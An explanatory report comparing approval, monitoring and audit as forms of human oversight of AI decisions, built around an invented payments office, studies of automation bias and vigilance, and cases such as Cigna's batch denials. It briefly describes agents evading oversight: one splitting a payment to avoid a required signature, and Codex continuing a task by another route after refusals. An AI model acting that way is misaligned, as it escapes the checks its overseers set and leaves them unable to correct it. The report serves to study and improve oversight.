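# Approval, monitoring and audit as models of human oversight of AI decisions

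## Three ways for a person to oversee an AI system's decisions

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person follows the system's decisions and has the power to change them. Public agencies, banks and hospitals now use software to decide questions that clerks or doctors used to handle, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or an urgent appointment. They usually have people check the results, in some fields because the law requires it. But putting a person into the process does not by itself lead to better outcomes, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Much depends on when the person steps in and what the system does in the meantime.

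Approval, monitoring and audit differ in whether a person acts before, during or after a decision takes effect, and in what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, a decision takes effect only after a person agrees to it. Under monitoring, decisions take effect at once while a person watches, and they stand unless that person stops or reverses them. In an audit, a person examines decisions, usually a sample, after they have taken effect. A "reviewer" is anyone who approves, monitors or audits decisions.

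Suppose an AI system in a payments office decides to pay an invoice a second time while the reviewer is at lunch. Under approval, the payment waits for the reviewer, as do all the correct payments behind it in the queue. Under monitoring, the payment goes out, and the office recovers the money only if the reviewer returns in time to reverse it. Under audit, the payment goes out whether or not the reviewer is present, and the office may never discover the error if the invoice isn't included in the audit sample.

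If the reviewer is absent, approval stops every decision, while monitoring and audit let every decision through. Suppliers waiting for their money will complain about an unattended approval queue within hours, but an unattended monitoring desk goes unnoticed until somebody adds up the losses. Approval gives no such protection against a reviewer who is present but clicks "yes" without reading.

All three models assume a reviewer who can act. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a means of intervening, and the reviewer needs enough information to judge the decision, enough standing to overrule it, and the intention to do the job properly. Poland's public employment service met the first condition, at least on paper. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support,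 and its advisers had the authority to override the result. But they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

### Loops and levels of automation

Most writing on the subject instead uses terms based on the idea of a loop. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's advisory panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, uses three such terms. In its wording, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which in many cases is "neither possible nor ...". A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors it in operation. A human in command oversees the system as a whole, including whether to use it at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists choices of this kind: leaving AI out of a particular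 situation, setting how much discretion people keep, or retaining the ability to override a decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) still discuss oversight under the same three headings.

"In the loop" loosely resembles approval, and "on the loop" loosely resembles monitoring. The group defined "in the loop" as a capability to intervene, without specifying what happens when nobody intervenes. A console with a stop button beside every payment would arguably meet that definition, but it is a form of monitoring. "On the loop" also covers design work, which happens before there are any decisions to oversee. "In command" matches none of the three models, because the person in command chooses between them, and none of the group's terms corresponds to audit.

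Authors use terms such as "human in the loop" differently, so a reader who finds the phrase in a policy or a sales brochure should check what the writer means by it. Writing about military command in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) say that a human in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation, while a human on the loop controls only its planning. By this definition, somebody who watches the system and presses stop could be in the loop. *Principles into Practice*, also on military AI, reserves the phrase for a person who explicitly authorises each stage, as when a pilot uses an AI system to identify a target and then decides whether to engage. It adds "over the loop", for strategic oversight without detailed control, and "beside the loop", for a working partnership.

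Civilian usage is also inconsistent. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' association IEEE, extends the term to people who label data while a model is still in training. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, a glossary entry from the company Resaro, uses it for review before a decision, intervention during operation and checks afterwards, so it covers approval, monitoring and audit. The EDPS's own definition refers to "real-time" oversight instead of a loop, but this includes review before an output takes effect, so it covers both approval and monitoring.

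The distinction between requiring a person's approval and proceeding unless the person objects predates the Expert Group's guidelines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share the steering of remote underwater vehicles. Their scale of levels of automation later became a standard reference in aviation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At the next level, it carries out the action unless the person objects within a limited time. Above that, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the highest level it ignores the person.

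Writers on cockpit automation call the two sides of this divide management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, which corresponds to approval, the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it begins the next phase of the flight. The Airbus A320's flight management system, for example, does not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, which corresponds to monitoring, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. The rung with a limited time to object is a hybrid, since the decision waits, as it does under approval, but goes through if the reviewer is away. The lack of a guaranteed review probably matters more for safety than the wait does, so it makes sense to treat such a veto period as closer to monitoring.

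Treating oversight as a scale gives people more options than treating it as all or nothing. Pilots and air traffic controllers have argued for years about whether people should stay in the loop, but according to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, they are really arguing about which level of automation to use. A payments office can likewise require approval for a few large payments, monitor the rest as they go out, and audit a sample of all payments at the end of the month.

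### Four measures, and a fifth

To choose between the models, the office needs to know the waiting time, labour cost and volume carried under each. Waiting time is how long a decision sits before a reviewer gets to it. Under approval the supplier waits too, while under monitoring the money has already gone out and the wait uses up part of the recall window, the time in which the office can still undo a decision at little cost. Labour cost is the reviewers' hours multiplied by their wage. Volume carried is the number of decisions a given staff can oversee in a day.

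Reviewer attention, the care that a person still brings to a case after reviewing many others, is harder to measure. It can decline when a reviewer has too little work as well as too much, as in approval fatigue, where scrutiny falls as requests accumulate. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation had left operators with a great deal of responsibility and very little to do.

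The comparison needs a fifth measure, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The other four measure how smoothly an office runs, but not whether its oversight makes anyone safer. An office could do well on all four without stopping a single error. If a reviewer approves every request the moment it arrives, nobody waits, one salary covers the whole day's volume, and the job takes almost no attention.

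The catch rate covers only the decisions that reach a reviewer. The share of all errors that an office detects is the share it shows to reviewers multiplied by their catch rate. If reviewers see a tenth of the errors and recognise 80% of those, the office detects 8% of all errors. Under monitoring and audit, a detected error saves money only if the office can still reverse the payment.

### Automation bias

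A reviewer usually sees the system's answer before forming one of their own, which makes them catch fewer errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Even diligent reviewers acting in good faith tend to disregard evidence against a plausible answer, or not look for any, once they have seen it, and time pressure makes this worse. The EDPS adds that reviewers defer more readily when the subject is specialised and they feel less qualified than the system appears to be.

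Expertise gives reviewers little protection against an AI system's mistakes. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. The sample was small, but the drop is a problem for anyone who relies on human oversight, because reviewers are there to catch wrong suggestions.

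The evidence is mixed on whether a system that explains its answers is easier to correct. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose an antidepressant. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians made worse choices. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), however, concluded that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and there is an incentive such as money. Explanations probably help reviewers who use them to check the answer and harm those who take them as a reason to stop checking.

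In the extreme case, a reviewer accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them, so the decision is effectively automatic. Wagner (2019) called this quasi-automation. In 2017, police in Durham, in north-east England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police accepted its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure suggests quasi-automation but does not prove it, because reviewers should agree with a good system most of the time.

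Automation bias also differs from what happened to the Polish advisers. They may well have seen errors that they had no practical way to correct, whereas a biased reviewer does not notice the error. More authority would therefore have helped the advisers but not the radiologists. A more promising measure for the radiologists is to withhold the system's answer until they have recorded their own, as some AI-assisted radiology departments encourage. However, the review then takes roughly as long as making the decision from scratch.

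### The payments office in numbers

This example applies all three models to the same decisions in an invented payments office, where an AI system decides which payments to make. A decision is wrong if it sends out money the office did not owe. The numbers are also invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Decisions in an eight-hour day | 10,000 |
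| Share of decisions that are wrong | 1% |
| Cost of a wrong decision | 500 dollars |
| Recall window | 30 minutes |
| Average time for one review | 3 minutes |
| Cost of a reviewer | 40 dollars an hour |
| Catch rate of a fresh reviewer | 80% |

A real office would have to measure these figures. The share of wrong decisions is hard to measure because someone first has to check a fair number of decisions carefully. The 80% is also generous because it is for a fresh reviewer, and few people stay fresh all day.

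The system makes 10,000 decisions a day, or about one every three seconds over eight hours. Of these, 100 are wrong, and if nobody reviews any decisions, the office loses 50,000 dollars a day. Each review takes three minutes and costs 2 dollars in wages, so reviewing every decision would take 500 hours and cost 20,000 dollars a day. That is the work of 62.5 people on eight-hour shifts, assuming they never take a break or wait for the next case. Even if they all stayed alert to the end of the day, they would still miss 20 of the 100 errors.

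The same numbers show why an agreement rate like VioGén's is hard to interpret. A perfect reviewer in this office would agree with the system 99% of the time. One who catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a correct payment would agree 99.2% of the time, and one who approves everything unread would agree 100% of the time. A reviewer handles 160 payments in a full shift, and these contain 1.6 errors on average, so a conscientious reviewer rejects only one or two more payments a day than one who reads nothing. To tell them apart, a manager would have to include some payments already known to be wrong and check who rejected them.

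Suppose the office can afford one reviewer instead of 62.5. That reviewer checks 160 payments a day, or 1.6% of the total. If the reviewer picks them at random, the office can expect to catch 1.28 of the day's 100 errors.

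## How approval before action works

An approval gate is a point where software that has chosen an action must stop and wait for a person's answer. In the payments office, the gate would handle a 500-dollar invoice for office chairs like this:

1. The system proposes to pay the invoice.
2. Execution pauses. The system saves its place so that it can carry on later, and no money moves.
3. The reviewer gets a summary of the payment and the evidence for it, such as the invoice and the purchase order.
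4. The reviewer accepts the payment, edits it (by correcting the amount, for example) or refuses it.
5. The system records the answer, the reviewer's name, the time and the evidence on display.
6. Execution resumes, and the system pays the invoice, pays the corrected amount or drops the payment.

Most of this is routine programming, but deciding what evidence to show the reviewer is hard. Suppose the office already paid for the chairs last month. The invoice is genuine, the amount matches the order and the supplier is real, so a reviewer who sees only those documents has no reason to reject the payment. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the payment history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision: the information a person needs to judge an action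 may lie outside the action. For instance, an agent could split one payment that needs a manager's signature into three that do not, and each would look fine alone.

Approval prompts for agents often leave out even the direct effects of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information, showing the command but not what it would do to the user's files (some reports fall under both). For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script is approving whatever code the script contains.

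The source of the evidence also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in it, and agents usually choose how to present their own work. The payments office would do better to get the payment history from its bank than to ask the system why the payment is correct.

Even when a reviewer is well informed, the action that runs may differ from the one they approved. For payments, an approval gate can guard against this by tying each approval to an exact payee, amount and account, and returning the payment to the reviewer if any of these changes.

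### What the reviewer approves

When each action needs separate approval, the reviewer has the least to judge each time but is interrupted most often. The payments office would generate 10,000 requests a day this way. It can reduce that number by having the reviewer approve something larger than a single action.

The reviewer could approve a plan, such as paying every invoice due this week from suppliers on an approved list. This is a good moment to catch a misunderstanding, because the system has not yet acted on it. But the plan does not list individual payments, so the reviewer would not see the second payment for the chairs.

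In batch approval, the reviewer sees the payments and signs off perhaps 50 together. A duplicate may be easier to notice if both entries are on the same page. But one click approves the whole batch, and nothing makes the reviewer read past the first few payments.

The system can also do all its work in draft and ask for approval of the finished result. Programmers often use coding agents this way, reading and testing the agent's code before adding it to the product. A finished result is easier to test than a proposal, but an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the end result. Approving a finished result also works only if the draft affects nobody before approval, which is true of an unsent payment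 file but not of an email exchange with a supplier.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

With coding agents, the reviewer is usually the person who gave the agent its task. That person must judge whether each step is safe, but every refusal delays their own work. An office can avoid this conflict by having one person order chairs and another approve the payment. The second person has no stake in the payment but probably knows less about the order.

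For large payments, the office might want two reviewers. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. The real figure would be higher, because both look at the same screen with the same gaps in the evidence.

The software also has to do something with a request that nobody answers, and the designer has several options:

- Hold the request until somebody answers. No payment goes out without review, but the evidence gets old. If a colleague pays the invoice by hand on Wednesday, a reviewer who approves it on Friday from Monday's records pays it twice, so the system should check again before it resumes.
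- Let the request expire, which counts as a refusal. The office then has to tell the supplier, and it must stop the system from submitting the same request again and again until somebody gives in.
- Pass the request to a stand-in. This keeps the review, at the price of having a second person available.
- Go ahead after a time limit. This is the veto period from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it gives up the guarantee that somebody looks.

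Leaving a request unanswered can be risky. A late payment may incur a penalty, and in a hospital an unanswered request for an urgent appointment could do more harm than a mistaken approval. For ordinary invoices, the best default seems to be to pass an unanswered request to a stand-in reviewer, then let it expire if the stand-in doesn't answer either. But if requests arrive faster than the reviewers can answer them, more and more will expire.

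### Gates on current agent platforms

Agent platforms mostly sort actions before requesting a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has five permission levels, which range from requiring approval for every dangerous action to requiring no approval at all.

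Other companies offer different versions of the approval step. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch while it worked, which is monitoring rather than approval. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand the action back to a person who changes the details or adds information. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer require a person to approve, edit or reject each use of a given tool.

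The option to edit lets a reviewer correct a small mistake in a payment. Without it, the reviewer must either approve the payment with the mistake or send the whole job back, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to approve it.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the IMDA, advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent and anything else the user has marked. A duplicate payment for chairs is a small, ordinary transaction, so it might not fall into any of these categories.

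### How programmers answer permission requests

The most detailed account of how people respond to approval requests comes from Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

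Their decisions depended heavily on context. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read files, and 82.2% were more willing if it ran in an isolated environment. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Two thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task they had set, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

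These rules of thumb are sensible as rough estimates of how much could go wrong, but people who use them save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place. A second payment for the chairs doesn't look risky or out of place, so it would get little scrutiny. Repetition reduces scrutiny further. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and users of Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts.

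An agent may also treat a refusal as a ban on one action when the person meant to rule out the whole approach. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped requesting approval but carried on with the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new route respected the earlier refusals. In the payments office, "refused" could mean that the amount is wrong or that nobody should pay this supplier again, so the gate should require the reviewer to specify which.

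Because approving each action is tiring, some people prefer to set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task needed, than people who approved each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under user-written rules, only 15 ran automatically. Users approved the other 133 when the system asked them, as their rules required. The comparison is imperfect because these users saw requests only for actions they had earlier marked "ask".

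Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people may overrate how careful they are. In the survey, 73% claimed to fully understand what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees admitted that they understood only partly or not at all.

### Does the reviewer improve the decision?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured people's behavior rather than asking them about it. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made an automatic check fail, and one with a hidden error that passed the check. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it, question the agent and make changes,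 and they handed in the work when they were satisfied, which amounts to approving a finished result.

The study separates three things that the word "oversight" tends to run together. Perceived oversight is how well people think they checked the work, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check it, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error. On the 71 hidden-error tasks with a usable result, the three came apart:

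| Kind of oversight | How the study measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Confidence and thoroughness, self-rated from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained |
| Behavioural | Reading code, running tests, asking questions | At least one extra check in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether the participant fixed the error | Fixed in 28 of 71 tasks |

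Almost everyone checked the agent's work, but most still missed the error. In one task the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of these they did not recognise the error.

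Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 16.7%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that an office should choose reviewers who know the subject over those who know the tool. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. It isn't clear how much of the extra time went into checking more carefully and how much into fixing the error.

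After participants saw how their first-round solutions had done, the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice may explain part of the rise. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at most.

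Overall, the participants fixed 39% of the hidden errors. At that rate, reviewers in the payments office who looked at every payment would miss 61 of the day's 100 errors instead of 20. The 39% is only a rough estimate for other settings, because the researchers planted the errors themselves and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. But a reviewer's confidence and activity are probably poor guides to the catch rate in other settings too.

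Like the programmers checking code, the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did worse when the AI system was wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger test, on discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decide whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI system. Professionals given a system that discriminated were as likely to follow its recommendations as those given a fair one.

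Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the system's advice in only 55% of cases, and were no more likely to overrule it when it was biased. If reviewers in the payments office refused 45% of payments at random, they would stop 45 of the 100 wrong payments and 4,455 of the 9,900 correct ones. A manager who judged them by their willingness to overrule the system would rate them highly, even though they refused correct payments as often as wrong ones.

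Choices made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although some remained (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to the European Commission's summary of the project. A reviewer who shares the system's bias, or has no reason to oppose it, is unlikely to correct it, no matter how much time and evidence the approval step provides.

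### Approval in form only

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it would accept for each illness, and an algorithm flagged claims that didn't match. According to former employees, the doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former doctor said 50 took about ten seconds.

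Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a case, as in the payments office, the same claims would have taken 15,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody went without care as a result. It declined to answer detailed questions about the figures. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, defended it on grounds of cost, saying that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

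This process formally had nearly everything an approval gate needs. A qualified person with the authority to refuse had to sign before a denial went out, and the company kept records. But if the former employees are right, the doctors signed without any evidence in front of them. One patient, himself a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One reversal is little evidence of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would not reveal the number either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

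### The case against requiring approval

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm even when everybody follows them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green uses "human oversight" in a sense close to approval, meaning a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk-assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

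Green argues that many human oversight policies let a government use an algorithm for serious decisions on condition that a person has the final say, though most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. In his view, the condition therefore gives little protection but makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed, who may have had little chance to catch the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

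Approval can still be defended on the grounds that it gives somebody the chance to refuse and puts a name on the decision. A reviewer who stops 39 of 100 wrong payments is better than no reviewer. The Cigna case partly supports this defence. The signed letter gave the patient a decision to contest, and the company's monthly counts of each doctor's denials helped reporters show what was happening. But the case also supports Green, because the doctors' signatures made a list of rules look like medical judgement.

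Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the organisation would do without the reviewer. If the payments office would run the same system anyway, the reviewer can only reduce the losses from wrong payments. But suppose the office buys a cheaper system because people will review the payments, and this system gets 3% of them wrong instead of 1%. In 10,000 payments, reviewers who catch 39% of the 300 errors let 183 through, more than the 100 that the better system would have made without review.

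The point about accountability is weaker because, although a signature shows who agreed, it is unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had neither the time nor the evidence to find. Dissanayake and colleagues make a similar point about programmers, who can remain formally responsible for code without understanding it well enough to judge it. Approval records are more useful for holding the organisation to account, provided somebody outside it can see them.

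Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and obtain public approval. Where a person must approve decisions before they take effect, that evidence would have to include the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

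## How monitoring during operation works

Under monitoring, whether the office gets back the 500 dollars from the second payment for its chairs depends on a chain of steps:

1. The system sends the payment.
2. The software records the payee, the amount, the time and the invoice behind the payment.
3. A reviewer watching the records, or an alarm connected to them, picks up that something is wrong.
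4. The reviewer works out what happened. It could be a duplicate, or the office may have ordered more chairs.
5. The reviewer reverses the payment, corrects the system's instructions, or stops the system and takes over by hand.

Monitoring works only if someone can notice an error, understand it and act on it before the harm becomes permanent. In the payments office, that means within the 30-minute recall window. Understanding a case takes three minutes, the same as an ordinary review. If reversing a payment takes another two, someone has to notice the error within 25 minutes.

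Every half hour, 625 payments go out, and a reviewer who spends three minutes on each can examine ten of them. Examining them all would take 62.5 reviewers, the same number as approval. A lone reviewer must either skim each payment in just under three seconds or rely on something else to flag the suspicious ones.

Skimming works better for faults that affect many decisions at once. Suppose a software update makes the system pay every invoice twice. The office loses about 10,400 dollars a minute, but anyone who glances at the screen should see the pairs. A reviewer who stops the system after ten minutes has to recall 208 duplicates, which takes seven hours at two minutes each, so the office also needs a way to reverse payments in bulk.

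### What a long watch does to attention

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on how well people keep watch, a practical problem for wartime radar operators. In his best-known task, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. This decline in detecting rare events during a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a study of how to detect the decrement from brain activity.

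*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that urging people to pay attention made no difference in Mackworth's experiments, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced it, but took up about a tenth of the watch. Feedback is harder to arrange in a payments office, which would have to plant wrong payments and tell reviewers afterwards how many they missed.

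Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report one. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by catching 80% of wrong payments and mistakenly stopping 5% of correct ones, and by the afternoon catches only 60% of wrong payments. If the reviewer has only become more cautious about reporting, mistaken stops should also fall, to about 1.3% on the theory's usual assumptions. If mistaken stops stay at 5%, the reviewer has become worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones.

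According to research summarised in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, much of the decline may be caution caused by low motivation or effort. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments on both sides and add another possibility, that people look away or daydream for part of the watch. Like caution, this reduces both correct and mistaken reports, so the two are easily confused. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many common tasks produce too few mistaken reports to measure sensitivity and criterion reliably. The cause matters to a manager because making it easier to query a payment might help a cautious reviewer but would do little for one who is looking away or daydreaming.

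Monitoring is harder from the start when errors are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which between 2% and 36% of displays contained a target. When targets were rarer, people made fewer reports, both correct and mistaken. In the payments office, 1% of payments are wrong, which is below that range.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to office work. Most of the experiments used flashes, tones or dials, and results have been less consistent when people judge numbers or symbols. Comparing an invoice with a payment history is closer to judging numbers or symbols, so the payments office would need to measure any decline rather than assume its size.

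Watching an AI agent can also narrow a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. The websites contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a consent box already ticked. People then supervised the best-performing agent in a "watch mode" where they could override it and let it resume.

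With supervision, the agent avoided more of the traps than it did alone, but some still worked. The supervisors' attention narrowed, their mental load increased, and the interface gave them limited control. In the payments office, a reviewer watching the system fill in a payment form might likewise overlook last month's payment elsewhere on the screen.

### Taking over from the machine

A reviewer who notices a problem still has to understand it. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance, so people who understand a situation well may still handle it badly.

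People who do a job by hand build up this awareness as they work. A clerk who has paid invoices all morning knows that one supplier has changed its bank and that another has sent the same bill twice. A reviewer who has spent the morning watching correct payments may not know either of these things. When something goes wrong, the reviewer has to reconstruct the background in the limited time left to recall the payment.

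The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator is also supposed to take over when the machine fails, but gets little practice because the machine normally does the job, and gets even less as the automation improves.

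In the payments office, the first reviewers would probably be former clerks who knew the suppliers. Their successors may never have paid an invoice by hand. The office could have its staff process 100 payments a day by hand, which at three minutes each would cost 200 dollars in wages. This would preserve some of the skill, but a reviewer would not learn from it what the system had done that morning.

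### How many systems one person can watch

Researchers who study how people supervise robots call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it when it needs help. While one robot works alone, the person can help others, so:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

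Suppose the payments office also uses AI agents to settle disputes with suppliers, and each agent works for 27 minutes before it needs three minutes of a reviewer's time. The fan-out is 27 ÷ 3 + 1, or ten agents. By the time the reviewer has helped all ten, half an hour has passed and the first needs help again. If the reviewer also needs two minutes each time to recall what the agent was doing, interaction time rises to five minutes and the fan-out drops to 6.4, so the reviewer can manage only six.

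This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents need help at convenient intervals, whereas in practice two may need it at once. It also assumes that somebody knows the neglect time. An agent that makes mistakes without visible signs of trouble may seem able to work alone for hours.

Driverless taxis are an example of this kind of staffing. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had approximately 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each person on duty. China long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

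In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. Waymo replied that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a common pool of assistants. An available assistant gives advice, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. Most of the time the car resolves the question before anybody answers. Tesla's operators likewise watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one, though as a last resort they can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

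The companies work this way because of the time condition. Danger on the road can develop in tenths of a second. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Average one-way delays at the companies that disclosed them ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, not counting the time a person needs to read the message. The car therefore has to avoid collisions by itself, and people answer the questions that can wait, such as how to pass a blocked lane.

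Vehicles differ in what they do when nobody answers their request for help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck that got no answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's staff can approve a driving choice that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is closer to approval than monitoring. "Remote assistance" therefore covers more than one model of oversight, and a ratio of people to vehicles means little unless the reader knows which model is in use.

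The working hours would be hard to defend if the job required continuous watching. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla's shifts typically include 7.5 hours of active work. All of these schedules allow stretches of work long enough for vigilance to decline. Answering separate requests probably helps because each one interrupts the watch, but a night with few requests may be more like Mackworth's experiments.

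None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them unaided. That objection is reasonable, but the number of requests that people answer would still be useful. Without it, outsiders cannot estimate the neglect time or tell whether 70 people can handle the work comfortably.

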